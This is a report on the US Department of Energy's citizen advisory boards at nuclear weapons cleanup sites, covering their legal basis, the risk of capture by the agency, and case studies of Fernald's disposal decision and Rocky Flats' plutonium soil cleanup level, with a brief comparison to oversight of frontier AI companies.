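# Citizen Advisory Boards as a Check on Frontier AI Development

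## What the Energy Department's citizen boards are

A citizen advisory board is a standing group of members of the public who question and advise an agency or company whose work affects them. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has kept such boards since the early 1990s at the plants and laboratories that made the country's nuclear weapons. DOE's Office of Environmental Management runs the cleanup of these sites, and the larger ones each have a site-specific advisory board, usually called a local board. Its members are unpaid local people who read the plans, hear from officials and tell them what the community wants. Eight local boards were active in 2026. They have no power to stop DOE's work, but DOE credits some of them with changing cleanups that cost billions of dollars. Others lost direction or fell apart. This uneven record is relevant to whether ordinary citizens could keep watch over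 a powerful technical organization, including the companies that now build the most capable AI systems.

### What the weapons plants left behind

For about forty years the United States built nuclear weapons at sites in 30 states and one territory without managing the waste properly. *Advice*, Weeks's independent study of the boards from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists 79 million cubic meters of contaminated solid material, 1.8 billion cubic meters of contaminated water, mostly underground, and about 5,100 surplus facilities. Plants had spilled high-level liquid waste into the soil, buried radioactive and toxic material in shallow trenches and let mercury run into streams. When Weeks wrote, around 2000, DOE expected to spend up to $250 billion on the cleanup through 2070.

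Secrecy had let much of this happen. No outside agency licensed or inspected the production plants, and DOE judged its contractors mainly on whether they met their production targets. The Federal Facilities Environmental Restoration Dialogue Committee (1996), a panel of officials, activists, and tribal and local representatives, later wrote that the defense mission had "promoted a general resistance to external oversight". DOE had told the plants' neighbors for years that the sites were safe, but in the 1980s many neighbors learned they had been drinking contaminated water or breathing radioactive emissions.

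National attention came late, after the 1986 Chernobyl accident raised questions about several DOE reactors of somewhat similar design. Journalists and government investigators then found problems across the complex. In 1989, Energy Secretary James Watkins published a five-year cleanup plan and promised to work more closely with the states and the public. But DOE also signed legal agreements that set cleanup schedules, and Weeks reports that its officials later admitted they had knowingly promised more than they could deliver, to keep weapons production going and avoid prosecution. After that, even people who favored nuclear work had only modest confidence in the department. By 1994 the cleanup cost more than $6 billion a year, and its opponents had already shown they could force changes through lobbying and lawsuits.

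### The Keystone dialogue

The idea for the boards came out of a dispute over cleanup funding. Congress was debating a bill that would let states fine federal agencies for breaking hazardous-waste law, and the agencies feared fines for missing deadlines on cleanup work that Congress had not funded. They wanted an agreed way to decide what to clean first when money ran short. Ten governors had asked for a national priority system in April 1989, and 49 attorneys general backed a dialogue that July. In late 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the Keystone Center, a Colorado nonprofit that mediates environmental disputes, to bring the parties together.

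The group that became the Federal Facilities Environmental Restoration Dialogue Committee at first meant only to exchange information. According to the committee's own history, the participants agreed in October 1991 that there was no point in continuing unless they aimed for joint recommendations. It became a formal federal committee in 1992, and most people called it the Keystone committee.

Its interim report of February 1993 went well beyond budget priorities. The members recommended that agencies set up boards at contaminated facilities to give independent policy and technical advice to both the operator and the regulator. The operator is the agency or company whose activity a board watches, and the regulator is the public body with legal power over the operator. At the weapons sites, DOE is the operator, and EPA and the state environmental agencies are the regulators.

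The committee made more detailed recommendations in its final report of 1996. A petition signed by fifty residents should be enough to call for a board. Senior officials should attend the meetings and argue their case, and critics of a site should not lose a seat because of their criticism. The operator should pay for outside technical help where a board could show a clear need for it. The committee adopted text only when no member dissented, and its members included people from DOE and the Defense Department, so staff of the agencies under scrutiny had endorsed all of these recommendations.

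DOE quickly set up 12 local boards between 1993 and 1996, starting with one at Fernald, a uranium plant near Cincinnati. It put them under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the 1972 law on outside groups that advise federal agencies, and that choice still shapes the boards. The decision departed from the advice of the Federal Facilities Environmental Restoration Dialogue Committee, which had seen no need to put every board under FACA. The law lets an agency approve an advisory group's agenda and adjourn its meetings, and the Dialogue Committee noted that some communities believed an agency could abuse those powers. The Defense Department left the roughly 200 similar boards at its bases outside the law.

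The Department of Energy (DOE) wrote one charter for the boards at all its sites because the Clinton administration had restricted new advisory committees. A charter creates an advisory board and limits its scope, and the agency must renew it for the board to continue. The government approved this one in May 1994. Legally, then, there is only one board. Under DOE and EPA's *Site-Specific Advisory Board Final Guidance* (1996), a meeting of the Savannah River board in South Carolina counts as a meeting of the national board, but only the members concerned with Savannah River need to attend. Two DOE officials, Nielson and Brennan (2009), conceded in *US DOE's Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board* that the structure might have looked quite different had DOE thought of it at another time. The single charter saves paperwork, but if it lapses, every local board has to stop meeting.

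### From recruitment to reply

The procedure is nearly the same at every site, and the Department of Energy's *Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board Policies Desk Reference* (2022) describes it most fully.

To recruit members, the DOE field office at the site advertises in local papers, on the radio and at public events. It seeks a mix of neighbors, local governments, tribes, unions, businesses, teachers and environmental groups. The 1996 guidance suggested 15 to 30 people per board. The site manager then sends Washington a list of nominees, with their biographies and a table showing which interests they cover. Four headquarters offices, including the lawyers, must agree before the Assistant Secretary who heads the cleanup program signs the appointments. Employees of the companies that run a site need a written exception to join, and must stay out of votes that would affect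 their own finances.

New members get an orientation, which may include workshops, briefing booklets and a tour of the site. After that, they learn about the cleanup largely from presentations by DOE staff and contractors at board meetings. Headquarters sometimes reviews these presentations beforehand. The topics follow a yearly work plan that the board helps draw up and DOE approves, first in Washington and then at the field office. DOE can therefore remove a subject it would rather avoid long before the board meets.

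Committees do most of the drafting. A few members, sometimes with outside volunteers, take up one issue, question the site's staff about it and write a proposal. A federal official must be present. The full board must debate the proposal at a public meeting before it can go to DOE. Boards choose how they make decisions, and most have tried for consensus, with officials joining the discussion but not the decision.

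The recommendation then goes to DOE, which should "strive to reply" within 90 days and accept or reject the advice, in whole or in part. If DOE accepts, it should explain how and when it will act. If it refuses, it should give the board a substantive reason and, where possible, an alternative. Copies go to a local reading room or similar public place. This exchange is about the most leverage a local board has, because an official who rejects its advice has to give a reason that neighbors and reporters can read. In practice, the replies have been uneven. Members of some boards told Weeks that DOE ignored their advice, or accepted it and then did nothing.

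### What the law requires and what it leaves to DOE

Congress passed FACA to limit the influence of special interests on government and to eliminate useless committees. Most of its requirements concern openness. An agency must charter the committee, balance the points of view on it, announce each meeting in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette), and admit the public unless the agency head gives written approval to close the meeting. It must also keep detailed minutes, give the public access to the committee's papers, and assign a federal employee, the Designated Federal Officer, who approves every meeting and agenda, attends, and may adjourn the meeting in the public interest. The agency reviews each year whether it still needs the committee, and the charter comes up for renewal every two years.

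That list omits much of what determines whether a board is effective. FACA lets the agency choose the members, set their terms, and decide how much to spend beyond "adequate" support and whether the board gets its own experts. Most importantly, the law doesn't specify what the agency must do with the advice. According to the Department of Energy (DOE), neither FACA nor the regulations under it set specific terms for an agency's response, so the 90-day reply is an internal rule that DOE could drop.

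Nielson and Brennan write that, legally, the boards "are not independent", although their recommendations should come from independent judgment. This is awkward because the law gives the agency control of the committee's existence, membership and agenda, and relies largely on the agency's own procedures to keep it from influencing the conclusions.

### The charter of March 2026

The Department of Energy (DOE) filed the boards' current charter with Congress on March 31, 2026. The *Advisory Board Charter* lets the boards advise on any activity of the cleanup program, including waste disposal, future land use, and budget priorities. But they do so "at the request of" the Assistant Secretary or the site managers, and DOE decides how often they meet. A board that wants to take up an issue on its own initiative needs those officials to at least tolerate it.

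The charter provides for about 160 members across all the sites. The first charter, in 1994, allowed for 400, and in 2009 there were roughly 200 members. Most members must live or work in counties near a cleanup, and they need no expertise. They serve two-year terms, normally for no more than six years in all. The Assistant Secretary appoints members and can remove them, and the 2022 procedures allow removal without notice. Other governments may send liaisons, who can speak but not vote.

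DOE estimates that the eight boards cost $2.9 million a year, or about $360,000 each. Of that, $563,000 pays for four federal staff and about $2.27 million covers meetings, contractors, federal travel and administration. Members are unpaid, but DOE reimburses them a total of about $89,000 for expenses.

The estimate has no separate line for independent technical review, meaning analysis by experts whom the board chooses and directs and who do not answer to the operator. In 1996 the Department of Energy and EPA told local cleanup offices that they should budget for such reviews, because boards might need them before they could trust DOE's technical work. By 2022 DOE only listed them among the kinds of support that a board's funding "may include". A board can still ask for a review, but whether it gets one depends on the site manager. This is a serious weakness for volunteers facing thousands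 of pages of engineering documents.

Under their charter, the boards' duties are "solely advisory in nature". DOE may reject even a unanimous recommendation, and at most it must explain why. Environmental law and DOE's agreements with its regulators set the binding limits on a cleanup. Local boards work alongside those regulators, whose staff often attend the meetings, and a board may have more influence if it persuades a state agency.

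### Where the boards stand in 2026

The Department of Energy (2026) renewed the local boards' charter, which now runs until the end of March 2028. Its notice of March 24 called the boards essential to its business and in the public interest, the wording that FACA requires. Its *EM Site-Specific Advisory Board* page lists eight boards: Hanford, Idaho, Nevada, Northern New Mexico (which covers Los Alamos), Oak Ridge, Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River. Seven of these were among the original 12, and Portsmouth, in Ohio, joined later. The other five original boards no longer exist, including Fernald and Rocky Flats, which closed when their cleanups were finished. DOE gives "diminished effectiveness" as one reason it has dissolved boards in the past.

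The boards have survived, but not without change. In 2026, the Department of Energy replaced a board of organized interests at Hanford, in Washington State. Meetings continue there, and the department's July notice, *Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board, Hanford* (2026), announced one for August.

For 30 years DOE also had an expert panel, the Environmental Management Advisory Board, whose members came from industry, universities and government and advised the Assistant Secretary on how to run the program as a whole. DOE chose not to renew the board's charter, which ran out on January 12, 2026. According to the Exchange Monitor's *Administration not renewing nuclear cleanup advisory board*, members learned of the decision by email, and a DOE spokesperson gave no reason for it. The Energy Communities Alliance, which speaks for local governments near the sites, said it was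 disappointed.

DOE has not explained its decision, so it would be rash to read this as a preference for citizens over experts. The episode does show how easily DOE can end a body of this kind. It only had to let a date pass, without proving that the panel had failed or winning a vote. The local boards face the same kind of date every two years.

### Capture, and four questions to put to a board

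Critics of advisory boards worry most about capture, in which the operator controls a board's membership, agenda or information, so the board is no longer independent. The rules would let DOE capture any local board, because it appoints the members, approves the agenda and supplies most of the information. DOE also has a motive because, as Weeks points out, it wants public participation partly to make its decisions legitimate enough that lawsuits and protests will not block them.

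The local boards have worked under nearly identical rules but turned out very differently, and later evaluations tried to explain why. The powers that officials hold under these rules are therefore not enough to show that a board has been captured. That depends on how officials used those powers at a particular site.

Some observers told Weeks that boards at sites still doing weapons work had been taken over by local advocates who used them to stay on good terms with DOE. Members answered that they gave the department tough advice, though some admitted having a reputation for being too friendly. DOE need not have arranged this, so it isn't strictly capture in the sense above. Residents of a town that depends on the site's payroll may soften their advice without any prompting, which can be hard to distinguish from capture from the outside.

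Four questions help distinguish one case from another. The first is who sits on the board, and especially whether it has kept its critics, since a panel of contented neighbors can be sincere and still miss what the rest of the region is angry about. The second is what the members can find out. A board that hears only from the operator can judge how coherent a plan is but has no good way to test the numbers behind it, so access to documents and to its own experts matters a great deal.

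The hardest question to answer is what the board changed. Weeks learned that, at the time of her study, DOE kept no overall record of what became of the boards' recommendations. Even a high rate of acceptance would prove little if a board mostly recommended what DOE already wanted to do. The convincing cases are those in which the operator changed its plan after the board pressed for a different one. The final question is who controls the board. The test is whether the operator answers the board when it becomes inconvenient, or instead changes its members, agenda or budget.

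People can now ask the same questions of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do, keep much of it confidential, and make decisions that affect people who have no say in them. Many Americans are uneasy about the technology, which suggests that the companies have a trust problem their own assurances may not fix. DOE was in much the same position when it began inviting its neighbors to advise it. The unease does not show that Americans want a standing citizen board, meaning a lasting body of members of the public rather than a one-off panel or a group of experts, or that such a board would do any good.

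## Fernald: a board that shaped the cleanup plan

DOE officials have long cited the Fernald board as proof that citizen boards can work. It advised on the cleanup of a uranium plant 17 miles northwest of Cincinnati. Neighbors who at first wanted all the waste sent away agreed to let most of it stay there permanently.

The plant made uranium metal for weapons from the early 1950s until 1989, and released about a million pounds of uranium into the air, soil and water. The site covers about a square mile, and silos of highly radioactive waste stood roughly 1,000 feet from the fence. In 1984, a faulty dust collector leaked uranium powder, which drew national attention to the plant. The next year Lisa Crawford, who lived across the street, discovered that her tap water contained uranium at 180 times the federal safety standard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toxic legacy of the Cold War*.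 Crawford joined a neighbors' group, Fernald Residents for Environmental Safety and Health, that pressed for a cleanup. Residents sued and won $78 million, and Ohio sued and gained oversight of the plant's waste.

### Who sat on the board

By 1993 DOE's managers at Fernald faced several decisions they could not carry out if the neighbors went back to court. They hired an outsider, Eula Bingham, to assemble a board. Bingham had headed the federal workplace-safety agency and taught environmental health at the University of Cincinnati. She picked the members, drafted a charter in consultation with DOE, the regulators and residents, and recommended a chair, the law professor John Applegate. DOE accepted all her choices, and she had no further role. The board, called the Fernald Citizens Task Force, began work in August 1993.

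The fullest account of the board is *Beyond the Usual Suspects* (1998) by its chair, Applegate, who warns that his experience has made him biased. He counts 17 original members, including environmental activists, neighbors, township and county officials, union leaders, businesspeople, health professionals and educators. About a third had only a high-school education. One man whom Bingham had not chosen asked the board for a seat, arguing that no member shared his point of view, and got one. Senior site officials from DOE, EPA and the Ohio EPA joined the discussions but could not vote.

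Bingham looked for people who could work together, and Applegate thought that anyone who regarded cooperation as selling out should attend as an observer instead. Choosing members this way probably made for a better board, but it also made the board's near-unanimous votes a poor guide to what the whole area thought.

### A short list of questions

Under its charter, the board's job was to say what the land should be used for after the cleanup, how much contamination could safely remain, where the waste should go, and what DOE should do first. Together, its answers would form a plan for the entire site.

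The board left most other matters alone, which saved its volunteers time but kept them out of one decision that went wrong. DOE had to choose a treatment for the highly radioactive ore residues in the silos, and planned to melt them into glass. The board did not review the plan because the decision was imminent and the technology looked clearly superior. Jeff Wagner, who worked for the cleanup contractors, later told WVXU (2016), a Cincinnati radio station, that they tried the glass idea in a pilot project and "it just didn't work". The board took up the question only after the pilot failed, about three years after passing on it.

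Supporting the board cost about $250,000 a year, part of which paid for an independent technical consultant who turned the site's documents into summaries that members could use. Site staff came to meetings to answer questions. They once found that they had given the board wrong figures for soil contamination, and explained in detail how the mistake had happened. Applegate recalls that members respected them more afterward. The consultant gave the board some independence in interpreting the data, though the measurements still came from DOE and its contractors.

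### FutureSite and the price of removing everything

Members also learned from a planning game called FutureSite. They chose where to put the contaminated material, on the site or elsewhere, and saw the cost and risk of each choice. Applegate and Douglas Sarno described the game in the journal *Simulation & Gaming* in 1997, and a Department of Energy (2014) presentation still listed it among the board's achievements.

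The game worked because the choices depend on one another. The site's engineers were studying the same choices at the time. *Technical Approach to Finalizing Sensible Soil Cleanup Levels* (Carr, Jewett and colleagues, 1996), written by staff of DOE and its contractors, shows how the limit for uranium in the soil depended on the future use of the land. To keep the extra lifetime cancer risk for anyone on the site to one in a million, the soil could contain only 1.3 parts per million of uranium if a family farmed there, since they would eat what they grew. The limit would be 12 parts per million for a groundskeeper and 77 for a visitor to an undeveloped park. Natural soil in the area contains up to about 3.7 parts per million, so even some uncontaminated soil would exceed the farm limit.

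The uranium limit determines how much soil has to be removed. Lowering the limit slightly adds a lot of soil, because the plant's stacks scattered a thin layer of uranium dust over as much as 11 square miles. The engineers estimated 9.6 million cubic yards under the one-in-a-million limit for farming, and 2.7 million under a limit of one in 100,000.

Someone then has to decide where the soil goes. The estimates below cover only the soil, not the buildings, waste pits or silos.

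| Future use of the site | Where the soil goes | Soil to dig up (million cubic yards) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming anywhere, risk of 1 in a million | All shipped away | 9.6 | $4.2 billion |
| Farming anywhere, risk of 1 in 100,000 | All shipped away | 2.7 | $1.1 billion |
| Farming outside the disposal area, risk of 1 in a million | Mostly into an engineered facility on the site | 9.6 | $2.1 billion |
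| Farming outside the disposal area, risk of 1 in 100,000 | Mostly into an engineered facility on the site | 2.7 | $560 million |
| Parkland or industry, no farming or housing | Mostly into an engineered facility on the site | 1.8 to 2.4 | $420 to $530 million |

Anyone who wanted all the contamination removed had to defend the option in the top row. It would have cost $4.2 billion and meant stripping topsoil from miles of working farmland around the plant and hauling millions of cubic yards of soil across the country. Many of those farms belonged to the people the cleanup was supposed to protect.

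A compromise was possible because the most hazardous waste was at least thousands of times as radioactive as the rest, and there was far less of it. Shipping only that waste away would remove much of the danger with far fewer truck or train trips than moving everything, and the lightly contaminated soil could stay on site in a facility built to contain it. DOE and the board came to call this the "balanced approach".

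Applegate reports that residents had instinctively wanted all the waste taken elsewhere, but that by 1995 all but one of the voting members accepted a disposal facility on the site. It is hard to say how much of that shift the game produced, because members had also had nearly two years of briefings. They had also looked into how shipping the waste would affect communities along the routes and near possible disposal sites. The Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned From the Fernald Citizens Advisory Board Experience* credits this work on shipping with helping them avoid a not-in-my-backyard attitude. FutureSite probably helped by making members consider all the consequences together, whereas a series of public hearings would have let them object to each one separately.

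### From advice to binding decision

The board published its views on land use and cleanup levels in November 1994, and its full report in July 1995. It recommended that:

- no one should live or farm on the site, though other uses could be allowed;
- DOE should restore the aquifer beneath the site, the region's main source of drinking water, and protect it from further contamination;
- the most dangerous waste should leave, and the bulky, low-risk material should go into an engineered facility on the site;
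- DOE should speed up the work, to cut the cost of keeping an idle plant safe.

The members waited until everyone agreed before voting formally on most of this, except on the facility. They all agreed on the conditions it would have to meet, then split 13 to 1 on whether to have one at all. The report set out the dissenter's case in full so that the officials who made the decision would read it.

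Most of the board's advice on soil soon became binding at the site. Under the federal Superfund law, the planning stage of a cleanup ends with a "record of decision", which binds the operator. In an earlier record for another part of Fernald, EPA had left the cleanup levels open for review, partly in light of the board's advice on land use. The record for soil and groundwater followed in January 1996. According to Carr and colleagues, DOE and both regulators followed the board's recommendation to rule out farming on the site, and they chose the engineered facility. They set the limit for farmland outside the fence at 50 parts per million of uranium, which corresponds to a lifetime cancer risk of about 3.5 in 100,000 for a resident farmer. The plan to finish early also went ahead, according to *The Fernald Citizens Task Force*, a conference paper from the period.

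### The savings

Estimates of how much the board saved vary widely. Carol Henry, a senior DOE official, told a presidential and congressional commission that the board had saved about $2 billion compared with the department's original plans, a figure Applegate repeats. Carr and colleagues claim more than $3.6 billion. Participedia's *Fernald Citizens Advisory Board (FCAB)* (2010), a case study first written in 2001, reports that DOE's estimate for the whole cleanup fell by $4.3 billion, from $7.2 billion to $2.9 billion, largely because the work would end in 2006 instead of 2020.

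The $3.6 billion saving is the easiest figure to check, and it depends on a generous baseline. It compares the chosen plan with the top row of the table, which would have meant digging up 11 square miles of farmland. Few people would probably have wanted that once they understood it. Compared with the second row, where DOE still ships everything but accepts a risk of one in 100,000, the chosen plan saves between about $570 million and $680 million. This is close to the $700 million that Participedia attributes to keeping 80 percent of the waste on site.

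The larger totals are harder to credit to the board. The cleanup eventually cost $4.4 billion, far more than the $2.9 billion estimate but far less than the $12.2 billion forecast in a 1992 government report cited by the American Nuclear Society. Workers finished the main cleanup about 12 years before the report's forecast date of 2019. But by 1997 DOE was drafting a national plan to complete most of its cleanups by 2006, so headquarters, like the board, was pushing for a faster cleanup. A saving of several hundred million dollars from the disposal decision seems well supported, but nobody knows how much of the rest was due to the board.

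### What DOE built

A grassy mound 65 feet high and more than half a mile long now dominates the site. It holds about three million cubic yards of soil and building debris, wrapped in clay and liners, with pipes underneath to detect leaks. The woods, prairie and ponds around it have attracted nearly 200 species of birds. Workers mixed the silo residues with cement, sealed them in 3,776 steel containers and sent them to a private dump in west Texas.

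The site is clean only in a limited sense. The Los Angeles Times reported that soil on the preserve could still contain 82 parts per million of uranium, about 20 times the natural level, and that federal scientists think nobody can ever safely live there. The mound is designed to keep radioactive water out of the ground for 200 to 1,000 years. Groundhogs could burrow through the cover, so someone will have to trap them for at least that long. The Department of Energy's *Draft Sixth Five-Year Review Report for the Fernald Preserve* (2026) still covers the mound's cap, its leak detection and groundwater treatment.

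### The board after its big decision

The members decided to keep meeting after 1995, and in 1997 the group became the Fernald Citizens Advisory Board. Participedia describes an awkward period of 18 to 24 months when the board had little to do, before DOE realized that it needed a specific task. According to the same case study, the board later persuaded DOE to move waste by train instead of truck, and it warned about powdery waste in a silo, which workers then covered with a sticky liquid to keep it out of the air. It also urged DOE to consider sending the silo waste to Texas.

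The board had no term limits, and about three-quarters of the original members were still serving nearly ten years later. They knew the site extremely well, perhaps better than some of the officials who rotated through it, but the close-knit group could intimidate newcomers. A committee of the board also drew up the list from which DOE chose new members. This made it harder for DOE to pack the board, but it also let existing members decide who could succeed them.

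The board's influence later faded. Early on, members had allies at Department of Energy (DOE) headquarters who believed in public participation, but those people left. According to the board's own history, published by DOE, members felt they had less say in later years. *An Evaluation of DOE-EM Public Participation Programs* (Bradbury, Branch and Malone, 2003) reports similar complaints from visits to seven sites, including Fernald, in 2002. Many interviewees thought headquarters had come to care less about consulting them, and some objected that it had proposed new accelerated cleanup plans without asking them. The board closed in 2006, when the main cleanup ended.

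### How much credit the board deserves

Almost everyone who has praised this board had some stake in it. Applegate chaired it, and Carr and colleagues worked for the agency and companies the board advised. The Participedia study draws on interviews with Applegate and two people who worked with the board at the site. The order of events is better evidence of the board's influence than their opinions. The board recommended a land use in 1994, and a binding decision adopted it 14 months later.

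DOE had good reason to like the answer, though. The plan was far cheaper than removing everything, and Carr and colleagues write that there was little argument about dealing with the most hazardous material and that virtually nobody wanted to see farms on the site again. The contentious part was a permanent radioactive dump above the local drinking water. DOE could have proposed the dump on its own, but it had already lost the neighbors' trust and paid for it in court. Henry told the commission that involving the public let DOE take decisions "it could never make unilaterally".

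DOE had neither picked the members nor written their conclusions, so this was not capture. It does mean that Fernald offers little evidence of what DOE would have done with advice that cost it money. The board's most distinctive contribution was probably securing consent, though Applegate makes a fair case that it also improved the plan. The regulators had divided the site into five units, each with its own decision. Nobody working on a single unit could trade one kind of waste against another, but the board could look at all five together.

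Agreement was also easier because production had stopped four years before the board first met, so members never had to weigh the cleanup against jobs making uranium. A faster cleanup would end cleanup jobs sooner, but the union members on the board still supported it. Applegate adds that it helped that the site was small and its public easy to identify, but that the neighbors' closeness to the site and bitter history with DOE made agreement harder.

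Some critics object to leaving waste in place. Geoffrey Fettus, a lawyer at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, told the Los Angeles Times that DOE was lowering its standards and leaving more and more waste at its sites, although his main example was in South Carolina. Crawford, who had more reason than most to be angry, defended the bargain at Fernald. "Are we totally cleaned up? No," she said. "Could we have gotten a better cleanup? No."

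Texans had no such part in the bargain. Every member of the original board had some connection to Fernald or the area around it, and Applegate acknowledged that people in the arid West wouldn't want radioactive waste next door any more than Ohioans did. The members studied the effects on places that might receive the waste, and they spared those places a great deal by keeping most of it at Fernald. But they were still deciding how much of their own waste to send to people who had no vote on the board.

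## Rocky Flats: a board with its own experts

The Fernald board's consultant explained DOE's figures to its members. At Rocky Flats, a former plutonium plant 16 miles northwest of Denver, citizens went further and hired scientists to recalculate the most disputed figure in the cleanup, the amount of plutonium that could stay in the soil. In 1996 the agencies in charge proposed 651 picocuries per gram. The citizens' contractor recommended 35, and in 2003 the agencies adopted 50. (A picocurie is a small unit of radioactivity, equal to about two atoms decaying per minute.)

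The plant had made weapons parts from plutonium and uranium. Fires in 1957 and 1969 released radioactive material, but the largest release came from drums of plutonium-contaminated oil that leaked at an outdoor storage area. Strong winds then spread the contaminated soil eastward. About 400 acres of factory buildings stood inside a buffer zone of roughly 6,150 acres, and the argument was mostly about the soil in that zone.

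### A corporation that lived on a grant

The Rocky Flats Citizens Advisory Board began work in October 1993. According to the Rocky Flats Stewardship Council's *Rocky Flats Citizens Advisory Board*, 83 volunteers served on it over 13 years, including neighbors, plant workers, academics, local officials and members of peace groups. They sent the agencies 117 recommendations, all reached by consensus.

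The board was a nonprofit corporation with its own executive director and an office away from the site, and it could hire people. In 1997 it hired an outside contractor to review how the plant monitored air, water and soil. But it was still a federal advisory committee like the other local boards, and all of its money came from a DOE grant, so it could choose an expert but needed DOE to agree to pay for a large study.

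The board's corporate status also could not guarantee that the site's managers told it the truth. *Migration of Plutonium in the Soil at Rocky Flats* (Moore, 1998) describes an episode from 1995. Iggy Litaor, a soil scientist under contract at the plant, reported that heavy spring rain had moved plutonium through the soil, which he had not expected from his earlier work. Kaiser-Hill, the company that ran the cleanup, ended his contract within weeks. That October, his supervisor told the board that Litaor's funding was fully restored, but a month later members learned that this was false.

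Moore belonged to a Boulder peace group that opposed the agencies on most issues. The scientific dispute was also less one-sided than the personnel story. Reviewers hired by Kaiser-Hill faulted Litaor for neglecting the plutonium's chemical form. Litaor replied that he was measuring its physical movement, and that the company had given the reviewers an incomplete set of his papers.

### How to calculate a soil action level

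A soil action level is the concentration of a contaminant that triggers a response, such as digging up the soil. To calculate one, analysts work backward from a dose of radiation:

1. They choose the largest yearly dose that a person on the land may receive, measured in millirem. DOE's general limit for the public was 100 millirem a year.
2. They decide who that person is, which depends, as at Fernald, on how people will use the land.
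3. They estimate how much radioactive material reaches the person through each pathway, such as breathing dust or swallowing soil.
4. They add up the pathways to find the dose from each picocurie per gram of soil, and divide the dose limit by that figure.

The agencies used a computer program called RESRAD for the last two steps. In their 1996 calculation, each picocurie of plutonium per gram of soil gave a resident about 0.06 millirem a year. A limit of 15 millirem would therefore allow 252 picocuries per gram, and a limit of 85 would allow 1,429.

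Both limits came from a draft rule that EPA later withdrew. The draft capped the dose at 15 millirem a year for the expected user of the land and, as a safety net, at 85 for a resident if the legal controls on the land failed. The agencies calculated a level for each limit and took the stricter one. These are the agencies' figures, as given in *Determining Cleanup Goals at Radioactively Contaminated Sites* (2002), a study by ITRC, a coalition of state regulators. Its main authors included a Colorado official and a member of the board.

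| Assumed land user | Dose limit (millirem a year) | Plutonium alone (picocuries per gram) | Plutonium when americium is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor to open space | 15 | 9,906 | about 4,100 |
| Resident, after controls fail | 85 | 1,429 | 651 |
| Office worker | 15 | 1,088 | 562 |
| Resident | 15 | 252 | about 115 |

The last column is lower because the plutonium at Rocky Flats came with americium, a radioactive metal that forms as plutonium decays, and both count toward the allowed dose. The 651 picocuries of plutonium account for about 46 percent of a resident's 85-millirem limit, and the 117 picocuries of americium that could accompany them account for the other 54 percent.

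The agencies expected visitors to use the buffer zone as open space, but the safety-net limit for residents was stricter than the limit for visitors, so it produced the figure of 651. The Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats Closure Legacy* (2006) instead attributes the number to a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for a worker on open space. But ITRC and Moore both describe a dose limit, and calculating from that limit gives almost exactly 651.

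### Why people objected

Few people outside the agencies liked the number. It was about 17,000 times the average background level of plutonium in soil. Since 1972, Colorado had required special construction methods wherever soil held more than 0.9 picocuries per gram. The government had cleaned the soil at Johnston Atoll, a contaminated island in the Pacific, to 17 picocuries per gram, according to *Setting Cleanup Standards to Protect Future Generations* by IEER, a research group often critical of DOE.

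Residents also felt shut out. In 1995 the board asked for an eventual cleanup to background levels, once that became technically and economically possible. In 1996 it asked the agencies to delay setting final levels. The agencies adopted their levels that October as "interim" standards. DOE's managers later conceded that the complaint about a closed process "had some merit".

The board, local governments and activist groups then asked for an independent review of both the dose limits and the calculation. The local congressman, David Skaggs, asked for a review of the calculation. Moore reports that DOE agreed to examine only the calculation, which excluded the question of how much radiation people should have to accept.

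### The citizens' review

DOE paid about $500,000 for the review, less than 0.1 percent of the cleanup's annual cost of roughly $650 million. A separate body, the Radionuclide Soil Action Level Oversight Panel, directed the work. Its members came from local governments, public interest groups and the general public, and some had no technical training. The advisory board managed the contract. It also selected the contractor, Risk Assessment Corporation (RAC) of South Carolina, according to RAC's *Rocky Flats Soil Action Level Project*.

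The review itself had to be reviewed, and the panel let each interested group propose candidates for the job. An outside consultant chose reviewers from the list and told nobody who had written which comments, so people could not dismiss a comment they disliked as the work of the other side's expert. The Department of Energy credits this method with keeping the discussion on technical matters.

The panel formed in 1998 and finished in the spring of 2000. RAC worked with it for about 18 months, comparing cleanup levels at other sites, testing computer models and examining the assumptions behind the 1996 figures before making its own calculation. Officials from DOE and the regulators attended the meetings and received drafts, but they were not members and offered no substantive technical comments.

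The panel could replace the agencies' assumptions with its own, but it had less control over measurements from the site. Kaiser-Hill oversaw the studies of how plutonium moved through the soil. Members learned that conclusive results would not be ready in time for their review, and they could not supply the missing data themselves.

RAC recommended 35 picocuries per gram. At that level, there would be no more than a 10 percent chance that a rancher's child living on the site would receive over 15 millirem in a year. RAC assumed that the family lived on the most contaminated ground without a break, and that all their food and water came from the property. (RAC's own short summary of the project gives the level as 10 rather than 35, without explaining the difference. Both DOE and IEER report 35.)

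The assumption about whether people would live on the site made the most difference. The agencies expected legal controls to keep residents away, so they would let a resident receive 85 millirem. RAC allowed a resident only 15. That change alone lowers the level from 651 to about 115 (bottom row of the table). DOE had excluded the dose limits from the review, but the panel made a rancher's family the expected user, which had much the same effect as tightening the limit.

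RAC's other changes account for roughly another factor of three. The most important may have been its assumption that people would sometimes breathe much more dust, because a prairie fire strips the grass that holds soil in place. RAC also gave uncertain inputs a range of possible values, each with a probability, where the agencies had used single figures. It could then estimate how likely a family was to exceed the limit. The panel adopted RAC's recommendation and sent it to the agencies.

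### From 35 to 50

The agencies did not accept the panel's number outright. In 2001 DOE convened a larger discussion group that included the board, local governments, university faculty and some of the site's fiercest critics. The group met weekly for more than a year. The agencies did not explain until these talks that the budget would limit the cleanup, and that no one could compel them to do more than Superfund required for the expected user of the land.

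Some participants were furious. They thought it immoral to weigh the plutonium risk against money, or believed DOE had a duty to restore the land to its condition before the plant. But several local officials accepted that public money was limited, and some members of the advisory board questioned spending large sums to reduce a small risk. DOE's managers later wrote that they should have explained these limits earlier. The Rocky Flats panel had worked for two years without having to consider cost, whereas members at Fernald had seen the price of each choice while they were still forming their views.

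The agencies also redid their own calculation in public meetings. They adopted several of RAC's methods, including using ranges of probability and accounting for extra dust after fires. They changed the assumed land user to a refuge worker, the person most likely to spend time at the site after Congress decided in December 2001 to turn it into a wildlife refuge.

The agencies could still have chosen a high plutonium limit under the new calculation. Superfund generally allows a cleanup to leave the expected user with an added lifetime cancer risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. In the preliminary results that ITRC published, a risk of 1 in 10,000 for a refuge worker allowed 738 picocuries of plutonium per gram with americium present, more than the original 651. A dose limit of 25 millirem for the same worker would have allowed about 390.

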